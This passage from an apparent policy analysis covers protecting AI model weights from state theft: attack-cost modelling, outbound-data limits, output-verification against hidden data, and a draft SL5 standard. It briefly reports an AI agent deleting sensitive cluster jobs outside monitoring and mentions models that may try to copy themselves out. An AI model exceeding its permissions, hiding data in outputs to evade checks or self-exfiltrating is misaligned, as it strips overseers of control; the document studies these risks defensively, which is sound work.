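A state that uses only ordinary methods falls somewhere between non-state attackers and a state that uses its best tools. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's email got in by guessing a password, without using a zero-day. In May 2025, Anthropic described its new weight protections as measures against non-state attackers, so it did not promise that they would stop a patient state campaign of that kind.

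An attacker who guessed a password would probably get less far at Anthropic than one did at Microsoft. The commentary lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, a second person's approval for access to weights, a list of permitted programs and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Six of the ten have caveats that Anthropic redacted. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company has since cut the number of people with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default.

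Much also depends on the cloud providers that host a company's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that the weights are at most as safe as those providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that an update to the company's policy had excluded sophisticated insiders, apparently including senior people at the providers. Excluding them doesn't make the providers any harder to break into, though it may settle what Anthropic had promised.

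For OpenAI, the public evidence is thinner and consists mostly of the newspaper's two sources and Rosen's judgement.

### Failures that needed no advanced tool

Some past security failures give an idea of what simple methods can achieve. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The contractors could use the model but never reached its weights.

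The risk report also describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted many jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it. The company found out only because the jobs were missing, an obvious sign that a thief copying a file would not have left.

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so whoever leaked them did not have to break in. These leaks are weak evidence about a company that keeps every copy to itself, but they show that the number of people with a copy can matter more than how well the copies are secured.

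### How defences change the choice of tool

Under the rule from the first section, the best tool is worth using when (p1 − p0)V > c + qL. Suppose a state's best tools would cost $20 million more to run against an AI company than its cheap ones. Using them would raise the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points, and later operations worth $500 million depend on them. The right-hand side is then $20 million plus 0.3 × $500 million, or $170 million. Dividing this by the gain in the chance of success gives the smallest prize that would justify the best tools:

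| Defences | Chance with cheap tools | Chance with the best tools | Smallest prize that justifies the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 85% | 90% | $3.4 billion |
| Strong against ordinary methods | 5% | 45% | $425 million |
| Strong against almost everything | 1% | 6% | $3.4 billion |

In an example with invented numbers, a state values a company's model weights at $2 billion. If the company's defences are weak, the state's best tools would add only $100 million to its expected gain, so it should use cheap ones. If the company can stop ordinary methods, the best tools would add $800 million and be well worth using.

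Even if the weights were worth $10 billion, a state facing weak defences should usually try its cheap tools first. Its best tools would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, which would add $500 million and justify their cost. But trying the cheap tools first and using the best ones only if they failed would be worth about $9.8 billion, compared with $8.8 billion for starting with the best tools. The state would need its best tools in only 15 percent of cases. It should start with them only if a failed first attempt had more than about a 75 percent chance of ruining the second.

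A company that improves its security from the first row to the second should therefore expect more advanced attacks, though each is less likely to succeed. In the last row, a state again has little reason to use its best tools, because even they seldom work.

Nobody has published real values for these chances. The intrusions at Microsoft and the telephone companies suggest that ordinary methods work well against large organisations. But email and phone traffic leave a company's network all the time, whereas model weights normally don't need to. The chance of stealing weights with ordinary methods could therefore be much lower than those cases suggest.

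The risk report also gives reasons to expect more attempts to steal weights. AI companies are adding data centres at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. They are also making distillation harder and checking their customers more carefully, which makes theft more attractive than those other routes.

### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and RAND argues that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent than with a secret document, which a spy can photograph or memorise. It adds that most users never need to read the weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that takes in questions and returns answers.

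The company can then limit how much data leaves. The time needed to send a file is eight times its size in bytes, divided by the speed of the link in bits per second. For a model of four terabytes:

| Limit on outbound data | Time for the whole file to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.7 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days |
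| 1 megabit per second | 370 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the entire link without anyone noticing. If normal traffic leaves only a tenth of it available, the theft takes ten times as long.

A strict bandwidth limit still leaves room for useful work, because text takes up little data. At about four bytes per token, a link of one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens, or 23,000 words, every second, which is enough for almost 6,000 people reading without a break. But it is much too little for a popular public service. The link carries about 11 gigabytes a day, while Rinberg and colleagues write that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres daily. A company can therefore impose much tighter limits on a model that only its own staff use.

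Limits on outbound data protect research insights far less than they protect weights. A 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method would cross the one-megabit link in under a second. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a disk. Defenders have to calculate from the smallest useful copy of the weights, which may be much smaller than the original file.

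### Checking answers for hidden data

If an attacker controlled the server that runs a public model, the model's answers could carry stolen data out, hidden in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to detect this by checking whether the model would really have written each answer:

1. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one.
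2. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. With the same model, question and seed, an honest server should produce almost the same answer again.
3. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation. It already has the complete answer, so it can process many tokens at once, typically three to ten times faster than a server can write them.
4. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, so two honest runs sometimes disagree. The method estimates how likely each token was, given this harmless variation, and flags tokens that were too unlikely.

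An attacker who wants to avoid detection can then hide data only where an uncompromised server might have chosen more than one token. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers reduced the information that could be hidden to less than 0.5 percent, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

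The formula from the previous section, (T − D)², gives a rough idea of how much that 200-day delay, or about 6.6 months, reduces the benefit of theft. The thief gets about 3 percent of the benefit of immediate access if the stolen model starts with an eight-month lead, and about 35 percent if it starts with a sixteen-month lead. Slow leaks therefore matter more for a company that is far ahead of its rivals.

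The method covers only data hidden in the model's answers, and the company must be able to trust the server that does the checking. The largest model in the tests was much smaller than a frontier model. The paper also gives the false alarm rate as less than 0.01 in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. This hundredfold difference would matter a great deal to the staff who had to investigate the alarms.

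Rinberg and colleagues see the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. One of them works at Anthropic, which has built its own version. Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap in October 2026 that a prototype was running on its production systems and checking that outputs came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless error.

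### The SL5 draft and the known cases

In a March 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe defences meant to withstand an OC5 operation. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard. None of the known victims had such defences, so the cases cannot prove that the measures would work, but they show what the measures would have to stop.

Stuxnet got into the isolated plant at Natanz because people carried infected files inside. The draft also relies on an air gap, but adds stricter rules for the enclaves that hold the weights. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there, so Stuxnet's stolen Taiwanese certificates would not have been enough. Each enclave also has a physical limit on outbound data that should work even if every other measure fails. A thief would have to get terabytes out of an enclave, while Stuxnet's makers did not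 have to get anything large out of Natanz.

Under these rules, the company still depends on the safety of whatever it lets in. Approved software can have undiscovered flaws, and training a model takes enormous amounts of outside data. The draft requires the company to hold this data in a separate area while software and people check it for hidden attacks. According to the draft, today's checks are not good enough to stop a sophisticated adversary.

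The Equation Group rewrote disk firmware that owners had no practical way to inspect, and it probably replaced CD-ROMs in the post. To counter this kind of attack, the draft calls for approved lists of suppliers, physical inspection of components, and tests for counterfeits and tampering. It also calls for AI chips to have a built-in component that can prove which code they are running. Links between sites would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised device does not expose the data. If each device had a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, and the two chances were independent, the chance of both being compromised would be 1 in 10,000. They would not be independent if a state set out to compromise both suppliers.

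Inspection works best on parts altered after they left the factory. It would be much less likely to find a weakness in the original design, since every genuine part would have it.

The attackers in Operation Triangulation used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to get around the iPhone's strongest memory protection. Under the draft's proposal, AI chips would protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current chips don't fully do this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers generally don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

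A hidden test feature in an AI chip could defeat these protections, as one did in the iPhone. The AI company would have to rely on the chip maker to know about and disable every such feature.

The draft models its buildings on the rooms where American agencies handle secret information, and those rooms generally do not allow personal phones. A similar ban would stop an infected phone from recording conversations inside, but it would not protect what employees say or write elsewhere. Triangulation's operators spied on Kaspersky's managers through phones the managers carried all day.

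Trenchant had an air gap too, but its general manager copied exploits onto a portable drive. The draft would require two people to approve critical operations and two to be present in the most sensitive areas. It would also sort staff into five levels of access, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher level. These rules would make theft by one person much harder, but two people working together could still defeat them. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

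They also regard a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider. The first draft has no measures specific to this threat, though many of the defences against states would help.

### What isolation costs and when it could be ready

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that isolating systems, checking suppliers and restricting employees' access would all slow the development of AI models. The draft's rules could be especially awkward for training, because each enclave has to be in a single building and anything too large for its outbound link has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

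In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, but it had not focused on the physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A company has a commercial reason to conclude that isolation is impractical, because competitors that skip such measures could work faster.

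RAND assumed that frontier models have to be available online to customers, which makes them hard to isolate. That assumption does not apply to unreleased models, which are the ones a state would most want. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described one that Anthropic did not plan to release but used "heavily" for coding and other internal work. A company could put such a model behind an air gap without cutting off customers, but this would make work harder for its own researchers, whose tools and data would have to be behind the air gap too.

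Timing is a bigger problem. The draft's goal is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, and its deadline for a broad set of security improvements is July of that year. If these dates are right, the most valuable models could exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them at SL5.

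### Would any defence stop an OC5 operation?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six from national security agencies and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. Their views on how much protection is enough ranged from the belief that SL3 measures could suffice against even the most capable states to the belief that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The size of the weights is a good argument for the optimists. If a company keeps every copy behind a narrow interface with a strict limit on outbound data, an attacker who gets in still has to get terabytes out. None of the six cases shows a state extracting that much data past such a limit. Stuxnet mainly had to get code in, and the Equation Group's Fanny worm carried only small amounts of information out of isolated networks.

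Pessimists can point out that attackers often got around defences through something the victim trusted, such as a contractor's laptop, a legitimate software driver or a senior manager. A state with years and a billion dollars could look for several such weaknesses at once. SL3 measures also depend on the company applying them everywhere, and Anthropic's unmonitored agent shows how easily one employee or system can be left out.

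The optimists' view seems too hopeful for companies today, since even Anthropic doesn't claim to stop advanced state attackers. The pessimists may be right that no company could keep out a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. Better defences would still be useful, because a state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. If a company could stop OC4 operations, the state would have to choose between stealing its weights and pursuing another of its highest priorities.
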